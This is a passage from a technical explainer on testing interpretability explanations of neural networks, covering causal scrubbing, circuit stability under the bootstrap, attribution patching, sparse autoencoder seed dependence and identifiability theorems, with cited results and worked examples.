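Suppose a network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first is above 3, component B checks whether the second is above 3, component D reports whether either check succeeded, and the third number is irrelevant. The test proceeds as follows:

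1. Pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each component in the hypothesis, choose a random input that gives the same result at that step, and take the activation from there. For A, (8, 0, 4) will do, because 8 is also above 3.
3. For everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, take activations from any random input.
4. Continue until reaching the network's input, then compare the performance of the altered network with the original.

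If the hypothesis is right, all these swaps should leave the network's performance unchanged. Redwood Research measured the percentage of performance that remained. The normal network's performance counted as 100 per cent and, in the bracket experiment below, its loss with shuffled labels counted as 0 per cent.

A simple hypothesis about induction in a two-layer transformer recovered only 35 per cent. Revising it to let information flow along more paths raised the figure to 86 per cent. In a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced, two partial explanations recovered 88 and 84 per cent, but combining them gave 72 per cent. More specific hypotheses permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail.

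Causal scrubbing can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data. Also, if a hypothesis leaves out components that push the model away from the right answer, scrubbing removes their influence and may make an incomplete explanation look complete.

The percentages were also hard to interpret. A few months after publication, one author admitted to having been wrong about understanding them. The author thought that 95 per cent would suggest a basically correct explanation, but could not say how much a partly correct one was worth. Testing hypotheses with randomly chosen components in the same way would provide a reference point, as random circuits do for F.

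The same author later wrote that the team gave up interpretability research partly because of the poor scores. The author also thought one reason few others adopted the method was that it makes explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that researchers had used the method on small models with decent success.

### Worst cases

An average can hide prompts on which the circuit behaves nothing like the network. For the indirect-object circuit, Miller and colleagues found a wide spread of scores across prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. To study the failures directly, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts for each of three circuits. They computed the KL divergence between the network's output and the circuit's output for all one million pairs:

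| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The greater-than circuit did best, although it had failed every idealised test. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the network's. The worst indirect-object cases often involved romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace, which may activate components outside the circuit. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst cases used the same corrupted prompt, which contained a variable called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the real prompt didn't contain it.

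This evaluation is harsher than the original ones. The corrupted indirect-object prompts could differ from the real ones in place and object as well as in names, whereas previously only the names differed. Some of the divergence may come from mixing prompts with different places and objects.

Such a search needs 59 randomly sampled prompts for the largest divergence to be an upper bound on the true 95th percentile with 95 per cent confidence. The largest of n divergences is below that percentile only if all n divergences are, which has probability 0.95ⁿ, or just under 5 per cent for n = 59. The same reasoning gives 299 prompts for the 99th percentile and 2,995 for the 99.9th. The maximum is a loose bound, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that a tighter one for the 99th percentile takes 1,049 prompts.

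Sampling cannot bound the worst case itself unless it covers every prompt. The million pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso treat them as 1,000 independent samples rather than a million. The guarantee covers only prompts from the same source, and the indirect-object dataset has just eight different objects.

The failures with romantic objects may be caused by something more fundamental than a few missing edges. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard discovery methods average over all the prompts in a task and return one circuit, without testing whether the network handles those prompts the same way. If GPT-2 uses another mechanism when the gift is a necklace, adding edges to the original circuit might improve its score but combine two separate mechanisms in one circuit.

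## Measuring how much an explanation changes when the analysis is repeated

Tests of faithfulness and minimality evaluate a circuit that someone has already found. A different sample of prompts might have led to a different circuit, and a sparse autoencoder trained from a different seed might have learned other features. To measure how much a result depends on choices like these, a researcher can vary them, repeat the discovery many times and compare the results.

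### The bootstrap for circuits

If prompts are cheap to generate, she can draw a fresh set each time. If she has only one dataset, she can use the bootstrap, which treats the dataset as a stand-in for the population it came from:

1. From a dataset of N prompts, draw N at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Run the whole discovery method on this resample, including the choice of any threshold that depends on the data.
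3. Repeat at least 100 times.
4. Compare the circuits.

*Data Analysis with Bayesian Networks* (2013) applies the same idea to other graphs learned from data and reports that features with high bootstrap confidence were rarely false positives.

The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43. To reach 0.8, they would have to share 89. The overlap also depends on the circuits' relative sizes, so a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 100-edge one scores only 0.10. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) uses as a baseline the overlap between two random circuits of k edges in a network with E edges, which is about k/(2E − k). GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so the baseline for 100-edge circuits is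 about 0.0015, and two circuits can beat it while sharing very few edges.

One hundred circuits make 4,950 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each circuit appears in 99 of them. An error bar on the average overlap therefore has to be computed by resampling circuits, not pairs.

A researcher can also count how often each edge appears across the circuits. *Bootstrap aggregation and confidence measures to improve time series causal discovery* (2023) points out that counting edges separately loses information about how they depend on each other. For example, two edges that each appear in half the circuits might always appear together or never appear together. If they never appear together, that would suggest the method is switching between two alternative routes.

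*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) uses the bootstrap to choose edges. It scores each edge on τ resamples and keeps the edge if the interval μ ± zσ/√τ clears a fixed threshold, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the τ scores and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent. This interval is too narrow because σ is already the standard error of the score. Dividing it by √τ gives only the error from estimating μ with a finite number of resamples. If μ and σ are both 0.02, 100 resamples give an interval from 0.016 to 0.024, while the ordinary bootstrap interval, μ ± 1.96σ, runs from about −0.02 to 0.06 and includes zero. The filter may still pick useful edges, but it doesn't provide 95 per cent confidence.

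### How attribution patching scores an edge

Computing the exact effect of every edge on an output score L, such as a logit difference, takes a separate run for each edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced, uses gradients to estimate all the effects together:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Here a and a′ are the edge's activations on the original and corrupted prompts, and ∂L/∂a is the gradient.

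A gradient measured at one point can give the wrong estimate of how much replacing an activation changes L. Suppose that L rises one for one with the activation up to 1 and then stays flat, and that a = 2 and a′ = 0. Replacing a with a′ lowers L by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. The version with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) moves from the original prompt to the corrupted one in small steps and averages the slope over them. If the activation falls evenly from 2 to 0, the average slope is 0.5 and the score is −2 × 0.5 = −1, which equals the actual change in L.

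The researcher then averages each edge's scores over all prompts and keeps the edges whose averages have the largest absolute values. She can decide beforehand how many edges to keep or, as in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), search for a number that reaches a chosen level of faithfulness.

### How stable the circuits were

Méloux and colleagues first compared scores from single prompts. For exact effects in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. For EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. An average over many prompts can still be precise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 3 per cent of the mean. But edges are selected using a cutoff, and if many have similar scores near it, small changes in those scores can change the selection of many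 edges.

The team then ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap resamples, on new datasets of the same kind, and on paraphrased prompts. The tasks were indirect-object identification, greater-than and subject–verb agreement, which means choosing a verb form to match a noun. The average Jaccard overlaps were:

| Model | Task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
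| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Indirect object | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

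The perfect score for GPT-2 small is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the methods tried on that task returned a single-edge circuit.

The bootstrap gave the least stable circuits, which is odd because two resamples should differ about as much as two fresh datasets of the same size. The resampled and new datasets probably differed in some other way, perhaps in size. The circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the network give different answers, also suggests this. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect objects, it was 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets. A circuit that disagrees with the network on about two-thirds of prompts is a poor explanation, and its instability is weak evidence about how stable a good one would be.

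Changing the method's settings also had large effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the greater-than task, one version of EAP-IG returned 28 edges and another returned 10. They shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086), yet their circuit errors were 0.19 and 0.20. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits for the same task. Only 464 of the network's edges appeared in any of these circuits, and seven appeared in more than 80 per cent of them.

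A further experiment used corrupted prompts made by adding random noise to the token embeddings, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between them was most erratic at around 0.2.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- report the average Jaccard overlap and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap resamples
- justify their settings and, ideally, test how much the circuit depends on them
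- vary the intervention, for example the amount of noise, instead of relying on one

They tentatively suggest a minimum Jaccard overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Under the bootstrap, only the one-edge circuits in the table meet this threshold. The study covers only EAP and related methods, and the Jaccard overlap weights trivial and crucial edges equally.

Mahale analysed the effect of settings much more extensively in a preregistered study of indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small. The study combined published choices of scoring method, ablation, evaluation metric and other settings in 15,840 ways, of which 7,561 yielded a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 0.04, partly because the circuits ranged in size from 10 to 10,000 edges. Mahale therefore also compared circuits of equal size by whether they lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. The circuits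 differed in this respect in 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits.

Across the full set of combinations, using the same sample of prompts hardly reduced the disagreement, while using the same evaluation metric reduced it noticeably. A bootstrap of the prompts alone would have missed most of the disagreement. However, this analysis weights every combination equally, including many that few researchers would choose.

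*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that circuits with different edges can do the same thing when the inputs vary but the task stays the same. Mahale's circuits don't seem to do the same thing, because their functional agreement was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

### Sparse autoencoders and the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M. The two differed only in their random starting weights. Each had 32,768 features, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

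The features of an autoencoder have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired features across the two autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's directions and once on the dictionary's. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features by this definition. Two larger ones for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30 per cent.

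Among nine autoencoders trained with different seeds, about 35 per cent of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42 per cent chance of appearing in another run, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Features therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. Some features found in only one run had good descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run can miss features that people would find meaningful.

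*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2 to estimate how likely each feature is to reappear in another run. About 52 per cent of features recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent recurred in at most 5 per cent. Removing unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the representation space in every run, so the autoencoders may have been dividing the same region differently.

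Stability and accuracy both depend on the autoencoder's design. The basic version had almost no unstable features but captured only 83 per cent of the variation in the representations. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active, captured 89 per cent at a similar sparsity. To get both, the paper pools the features from several runs, removes duplicates and starts a new autoencoder from those that recur most. After brief further training, the new autoencoder reconstructs the representations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

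In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replace the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input, and report dictionaries 17.6 per cent more consistent across seeds than the average of six standard designs. A comparison with the best of the six would be more informative. Training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim and Dasari (2026) use a single TopK run to predict which features will recur. Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to be stable than isolated ones.

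### Will more data help?

Suppose a researcher runs two discovery methods on separate sets of 100 prompts, then on larger sets, and records the average disagreement (1 minus the Jaccard overlap) at each size n:

| Prompts per run (n) | 1/√n | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.275 |
| 6,400 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 | 0.2375 |

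If she plots disagreement against 1/√n, both methods give straight lines. As n grows, the line for A approaches zero, so its disagreement is sampling error that more prompts will remove, while the line for B approaches 0.20, and more prompts won't bring it any lower. Disagreement should fall along a straight line because the number of edges close enough to the cutoff to be swapped shrinks in proportion to the standard error of the scores, though real curves are only roughly straight. The prompt sets must not overlap, because shared prompts inflate the agreement between circuits.

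*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* plots the share of unstable features in autoencoders against the amount of training data, from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share falls, then levels off near 8 per cent. Such a floor can arise when several dictionaries fit the data equally well, which is a problem of identifiability.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million. Reconstruction quality neared its final level much earlier, so it's a poor guide to whether the features have stopped changing.

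Differences in prompt wording can set a floor on how much circuits vary. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts' templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped a lot within each group but hardly at all between groups. This is compatible with the high overlaps for paraphrases in the earlier study, since an average over a mixture of templates can be stable even if no single circuit works for all of them.

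With T templates and m prompts from each, the standard error of an edge's average score is

√(σ_T²/T + σ_P²/(Tm))

where σ_T is the standard deviation between templates and σ_P the standard deviation between prompts with the same template. If both are 1, five templates with 20 prompts each give 0.46. Raising m to 2,000 only lowers this to 0.45, while using 500 templates with 20 prompts each lowers it to 0.05. A bootstrap that draws individual prompts misses the variation between templates, so the researcher should resample whole templates.

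### Stable but wrong

A method that always returned the same 100 edges, whatever the prompts, would have a perfect Jaccard overlap. The bootstrap measures how much the results vary between resamples, not how far they are from the truth, so a biased method can repeat the same error in every resample. For example, EAP's average scores are generally smaller than the exact effects.

Wu and colleagues prove that integrated gradients can rank edges in the wrong order. Suppose two activations, a and b, both go from 0 to 1 as the input changes, and the output is min(a, 0.1) + 0.3b. The true effects are 0.1 for a and 0.3 for b. Suppose a rises from 0 to 0.1 in the first half of the steps and from 0.1 to 1 in the second. The output's slope with respect to a is then 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so it averages 0.5. Integrated gradients multiply this average by the total change in a, which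 is 1, so a's edge scores 0.5 and b's scores 0.3. Using more prompts of the same kind would increase the statistical confidence in this wrong order.

Wu and colleagues instead multiply each slope by the change in the activation during that step. This gives a score of 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.1, which is correct. In their experiments, circuits from this method overlapped across samples about as much as those from EAP-IG, or more.

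Runs can also agree because they started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one random seed for every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection, so similarities between those dictionaries may partly come from the shared seed. The same may be true of the matches that Ghosh and colleagues report. In two of their three published examples, the matching features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights.

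To detect bias in the fast method, a researcher needs to compare it with a method that doesn't have the same bias. For example, she could compute the exact effects of a few hundred randomly chosen edges and check whether the fast method ranks them in the same order.

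## Checking whether the evidence allows only one explanation

A researcher could test every possible prompt with an unbiased method and still find two explanations that fit equally well. A question is identifiable if unlimited data of the chosen kind would leave only one explanation. In the framework of queries, explanations and errors, this means that exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest risk. When counting explanations, researchers usually ignore differences that don't matter to them, such as the order in which a dictionary lists its features.

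*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why several explanations can fit the same evidence. With probes and sparse autoencoders, the problem is mostly underspecification, because many models fit the same recorded activations. With ablation and circuit discovery, it is mostly overdetermination, because the network has several pathways that each produce the behaviour on their own.

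### Two pathways to the same answer

The paper illustrates overdetermination with a small network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1, so the output always equals X. The possible circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. To run a circuit, the researcher sets every unit outside it to 0.

The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, because with B at 0 the output still equals A, which equals X. {B} is faithful for the same reason, and {A, B} is faithful because it is the full network. Only the empty circuit is wrong, since it outputs 0 when X is 1. More data can't distinguish between the other three, because they are all correct on both possible inputs.

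Preferring small circuits eliminates {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B doesn't change the network, so any criterion that treats the two units alike gives both circuits the same score. Ablating one unit at a time doesn't break the tie either, because removing either unit alone leaves the output unchanged. Each unit therefore looks unnecessary, although removing both destroys the behaviour.

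The researcher can distinguish between the competing explanations by setting A and B separately to values she chooses. If a circuit that leaves out a unit is correct, setting that unit should have no effect on the output. In the table, "X" means that the output equals the input.

| Intervention | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
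| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} matches the network in every row. {A} and {B}, the small circuits that looked best before, each have a risk of 0.2 if the five rows are equally likely and X is 1 half the time.

When at least one explanation answers every query exactly, dropping queries can add to the set of perfect explanations but never remove any from it. A researcher therefore can't make a question identifiable by dropping queries, though adding them can narrow the set.

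The example is easy because its author knows that there are two pathways and where they are. Barez and colleagues point out that an analysis of a language model may find an MLP that retrieves facts about Paris without showing whether that MLP is sufficient on its own or is one of several mechanisms that work together.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched this network for explanations in two ways.

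In the first search, they started from circuits. They ran every possible circuit as a network of its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. They found 45,543 such readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

In the second search, they started from two algorithms for XOR, each a logical formula, and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They scored each match by interchange-intervention accuracy. After discarding any match that only covered part of another, they found 159 perfect matches. These included matches for both formulas, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

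Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. By that standard, most of the 45,702 explanations are incompatible with each other. The total may exaggerate the disagreement, since two circuits that differ by one idle connection count separately. The total also leaves out some explanations, because the first search assigned each gate to a single neuron.

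The team repeated the experiment with other logic gates, random seeds and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. The algorithm search found exactly one perfect match for fewer than 2 per cent of the networks, and the circuit search found exactly one explanation for none of them.

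These networks may be unusually ambiguous. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the small random noise added in training, so a candidate explanation can be tested on few cases. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the number stopped falling at about four gates.

A larger network had the same problem. Méloux and colleagues trained it to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. This network is still far smaller than a language model, but researchers have also found equally good circuits that barely overlap in language models. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

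### Flexible maps can align almost anything

Interchange interventions separated the two pathways above, but their power depends on what a researcher is allowed to swap. She usually rotates a layer's representation and swaps its values along a few of the new directions. A rotation is one kind of alignment map, which is any reversible function φ that rewrites the representation in new coordinates. She assigns some of these coordinates to a step of the algorithm, swaps their values between two inputs, applies the inverse of φ and runs the remaining layers.

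Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs have the same representation at any layer.
- At every layer, some vector would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
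- The network solves the task.

In the earlier example of adding 1 + 2 + 3, a researcher replaces the intermediate sum with 9 and expects the output 12. Each representation identifies its input, so φ can compute the correct intermediate sum from it. The combination of 9 with the coordinates of the original input may not occur on any real input, so the inverse of φ can map it to any vector that no real input produces and that makes the later layers output 12. The swap then succeeds because the map, rather than the network, does the addition.

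The second and third conditions are the most doubtful. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail when the vocabulary is much larger than the representation, because some tokens may then never be the most likely. This seems rare in practice.

The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn maps from data, using reversible neural networks for φ. In a small MLP trained to compare two pairs of items, linear maps worked less well at the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer stored the intermediate results there. The drop disappeared with the reversible networks, which reached more than 80 per cent accuracy even on an MLP with random weights. One algorithm stayed near 50 per cent with every map, which the team attributes to the maps'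 limited capacity.

They then tested indirect-object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Flexible maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. They also aligned it, less accurately, with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-weight models, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

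The perfect scores depended on testing the map with names it had been trained on. When Sutter and colleagues tested it on new names, accuracy was low. It is therefore worthwhile to test any alignment on new names, in addition to the usual comparison with random networks.

Linear maps tracked the models' abilities more closely. In the 410-million-weight model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance and was nearly perfect only after full training. Sutter and colleagues find the linear hypothesis appealing because of this result, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. In some cases even the linear map scored higher than the model, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

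### When the outputs fix the representation

Identifiability is achievable for some questions. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that a language model's output probabilities determine its final representation up to a linear map. Their theorem covers networks that compute the probability of token y after text x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

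where f(x) is the final representation, g(y) is a learned vector for the token, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. GPT-2 and BERT have this form. Suppose a second network, with functions f̃ and g̃, gives the same probabilities for every text. The proof takes four steps:

1. Divide the probabilities of two tokens, a and b. The sums cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).
2. The second network has the same ratio, so (g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g̃(a) − g̃(b))·f̃(x).
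3. Repeat this for M pairs of tokens, where M is the length of the representation. With the differences as the columns of two matrices, L and L̃, the equations become Lᵀf(x) = L̃ᵀf̃(x).
4. If both matrices are invertible, f̃(x) = Af(x), where A = (L̃ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the same for every text.

The diversity condition requires the matrices to be invertible. This takes at least M + 1 tokens, or 769 for GPT-2 small, whose vocabulary is many times that size.

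Given this result, claims about linear probes that hold for f(x) also hold for f̃(x). If a probe with weights w predicts a property from f(x), a probe with weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w makes exactly the same predictions from f̃(x). Claims about single neurons or angles may not hold for both, because A can mix neurons and stretch some directions more than others.

The theorem assumes identical probabilities, which separately trained networks never have. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models whose outputs have a very small KL divergence but whose representations are far from linearly related. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, explain that changes to tokens with tiny probabilities barely affect KL divergence, even when those changes accompany large differences in the representations.

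They prove a guarantee for a different measure, the logit distance d, which is the root-mean-square distance between the two models' vectors of logits. If d is small, the representations are nearly linear transformations of each other. KL divergence also limits d, but only weakly. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ, then

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

With τ at one in a billion, the multiplier is about 1.7 trillion, so even a tiny KL divergence gives no useful guarantee. The team also found this weakness in experiments, where student networks trained to match a teacher's logits preserved its linearly readable concepts better than students trained to minimise KL divergence. Similar predictions are therefore poor evidence that two models share a representation.

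The theorem also covers only the final representation, while most interpretability claims concern earlier layers. In four sizes of GPT-2, Roeder and colleagues found that representations were much closer to being linearly related at the last layer than at three earlier ones.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the theory to the earlier layers. They prove that if the outputs are identifiable, an intermediate representation is identifiable up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

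ε = cΔ√(2L + L²)

Here c and Δ don't depend on the model, and L measures how much the later layers stretch or shrink distances. If they preserve distances exactly, L = 0 and the error is zero. But the bound grows quickly with L, and a distortion of 1 per cent (L = 0.01) gives ε = 0.14cΔ. Later layers that discard information, for instance by giving many images the same label, shrink some distances to zero and break the condition. Nelson and colleagues say the condition is hard to test in practice, though common training techniques push networks towards meeting it.

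Where the condition roughly holds, researchers can remove the remaining ambiguity with independent component analysis, which looks for coordinates that are as statistically independent of one another as possible. In the theory, this leaves only the order and signs of the coordinates undetermined. Claims about individual directions then become identifiable too, meaning that retraining the network would give the same directions.

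Agreement between training runs is still weaker than recovering the true factors behind the data, because two networks can match each other without matching those factors. Nelson and colleagues therefore distinguish statistical identifiability, which is agreement between training runs, from structural identifiability, which is agreement with the true factors. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) draws the same distinction. Structural identifiability needs further assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers can seldom check those for text.

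### When a sparse dictionary is recoverable

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary D has more directions than the representation h has dimensions, so even if D is known, h = Dz has infinitely many solutions for the feature strengths z. Choosing the solution with the fewest active features can give a unique answer if the directions are different enough. Let c be the coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. According to a standard result in signal processing, a solution with fewer than (1 + 1/c)/2 active features is the unique sparsest solution. This guarantees uniqueness for up to five active features if c = 0.1, but for only one if c = 0.5.

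That guarantee covers the worst case, and typical cases are much better. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies features that switch on at random. If the dictionary's directions have low coherence and spread nearly evenly through the space, a simple one-layer formula recovers the active features with high probability. This works for up to on the order of d/log n active features, where d is the length of the representation and n is the total number of features. For 768 dimensions and 24,576 features, d/log n is about 76, though the real limit could differ by a constant factor.

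These theorems show that features can be recovered when the dictionary is known. An autoencoder must also learn the dictionary, and the theory for this case often assumes idealised data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, assumes that features occur independently, are equally likely and add linearly. The first two assumptions fail in real text, where "Tokyo" and "Japan" tend to appear together and some topics are much rarer than others.

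Real networks may break other assumptions too. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether autoencoders learn dictionaries with low enough coherence, and that the usual encoder is probably too simple to find the sparse solutions that the theory covers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites a counting task in which the model used a curved representation, which a dictionary of directions can only break into pieces.

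*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) shows how much these gaps can matter, using autoencoders trained on artificial data with known sparse features. In any one run, at most 3.6 per cent of the true features had a dictionary direction of their own with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The paper presents this as a measure of the gap between what is recoverable in principle and what training recovers, and doesn't claim that recovery is impossible. The 0.95 threshold is strict, so some other features may have had a rougher match.

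### What to do when several explanations survive

The most common remedy for underspecification is to restrict the class of explanations, for instance to small circuits, linear maps or sparse codes. Every positive theorem above depends on some kind of restriction. If the true explanation lies outside the class, the analysis will return a unique but wrong answer, and a high residual risk may be the only warning. Simplicity is also a weak reason to reject a rival explanation. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node, and in their networks sparsity didn't narrow the candidates to one.

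A restriction is an assumption, so readers need to know about it. *Position* (2026) lists assumptions that interpretability papers commonly leave unstated. For example, researchers who patch activations assume that the components they chose account for every causal pathway and that patching doesn't activate a dormant one. Stating these assumptions takes a few sentences, but they may still be false.

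Richer interventions are the main remedy for overdetermination, as the two-pathway example shows, but the computing time they need grows quickly with the amount of redundancy. Testing each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges separately takes 32,491 interventions per prompt, while testing every pair takes about 528 million. With three redundant pathways, the researcher would need to test triples. If different pathways operate in different contexts, the researcher also doesn't know beforehand which interventions will separate them. Interventions that combine activations from different inputs can also put the network into states that never occur naturally, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works.

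The remaining option is to report every explanation that fits. For the two-pathway network without interventions, a researcher would report that either unit suffices and that the data don't show whether the network uses one or both. Readers usually want a single clear explanation, and this approach doesn't give them one. A list of 45,702 explanations is useless to a person, and summarising what they share may not help, because explanations such as {A} and {B} have no unit in common. In a large network, nobody can list every explanation that fits, so a researcher can report only the ones her search found.

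Some questions about the set of explanations that fit the evidence can be answered without listing them all. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests asking whether different methods converge on equivalent features, which is easier to check than whether any method found the true features. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without stating what it is.

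A pragmatist can accept several explanations as long as they agree wherever someone will rely on them. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. {A} and {B} agree on every ordinary input, but an engineer who believed {A} and removed that unit to stop the behaviour would find that the network still behaved the same way.

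## Estimating the dimension of a layer's representations

The intrinsic dimension of a layer's representations is the number of coordinates needed to describe, locally, where a representation lies among its neighbours. Estimating it doesn't require choosing between rival circuits or dictionaries. The estimates usually depend only on the distances between representations, so rotating the representations doesn't change them. Researchers typically record one representation per text or image, for a few hundred to 10,000 inputs, and compare the estimates across layers.

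### Two nearest neighbours

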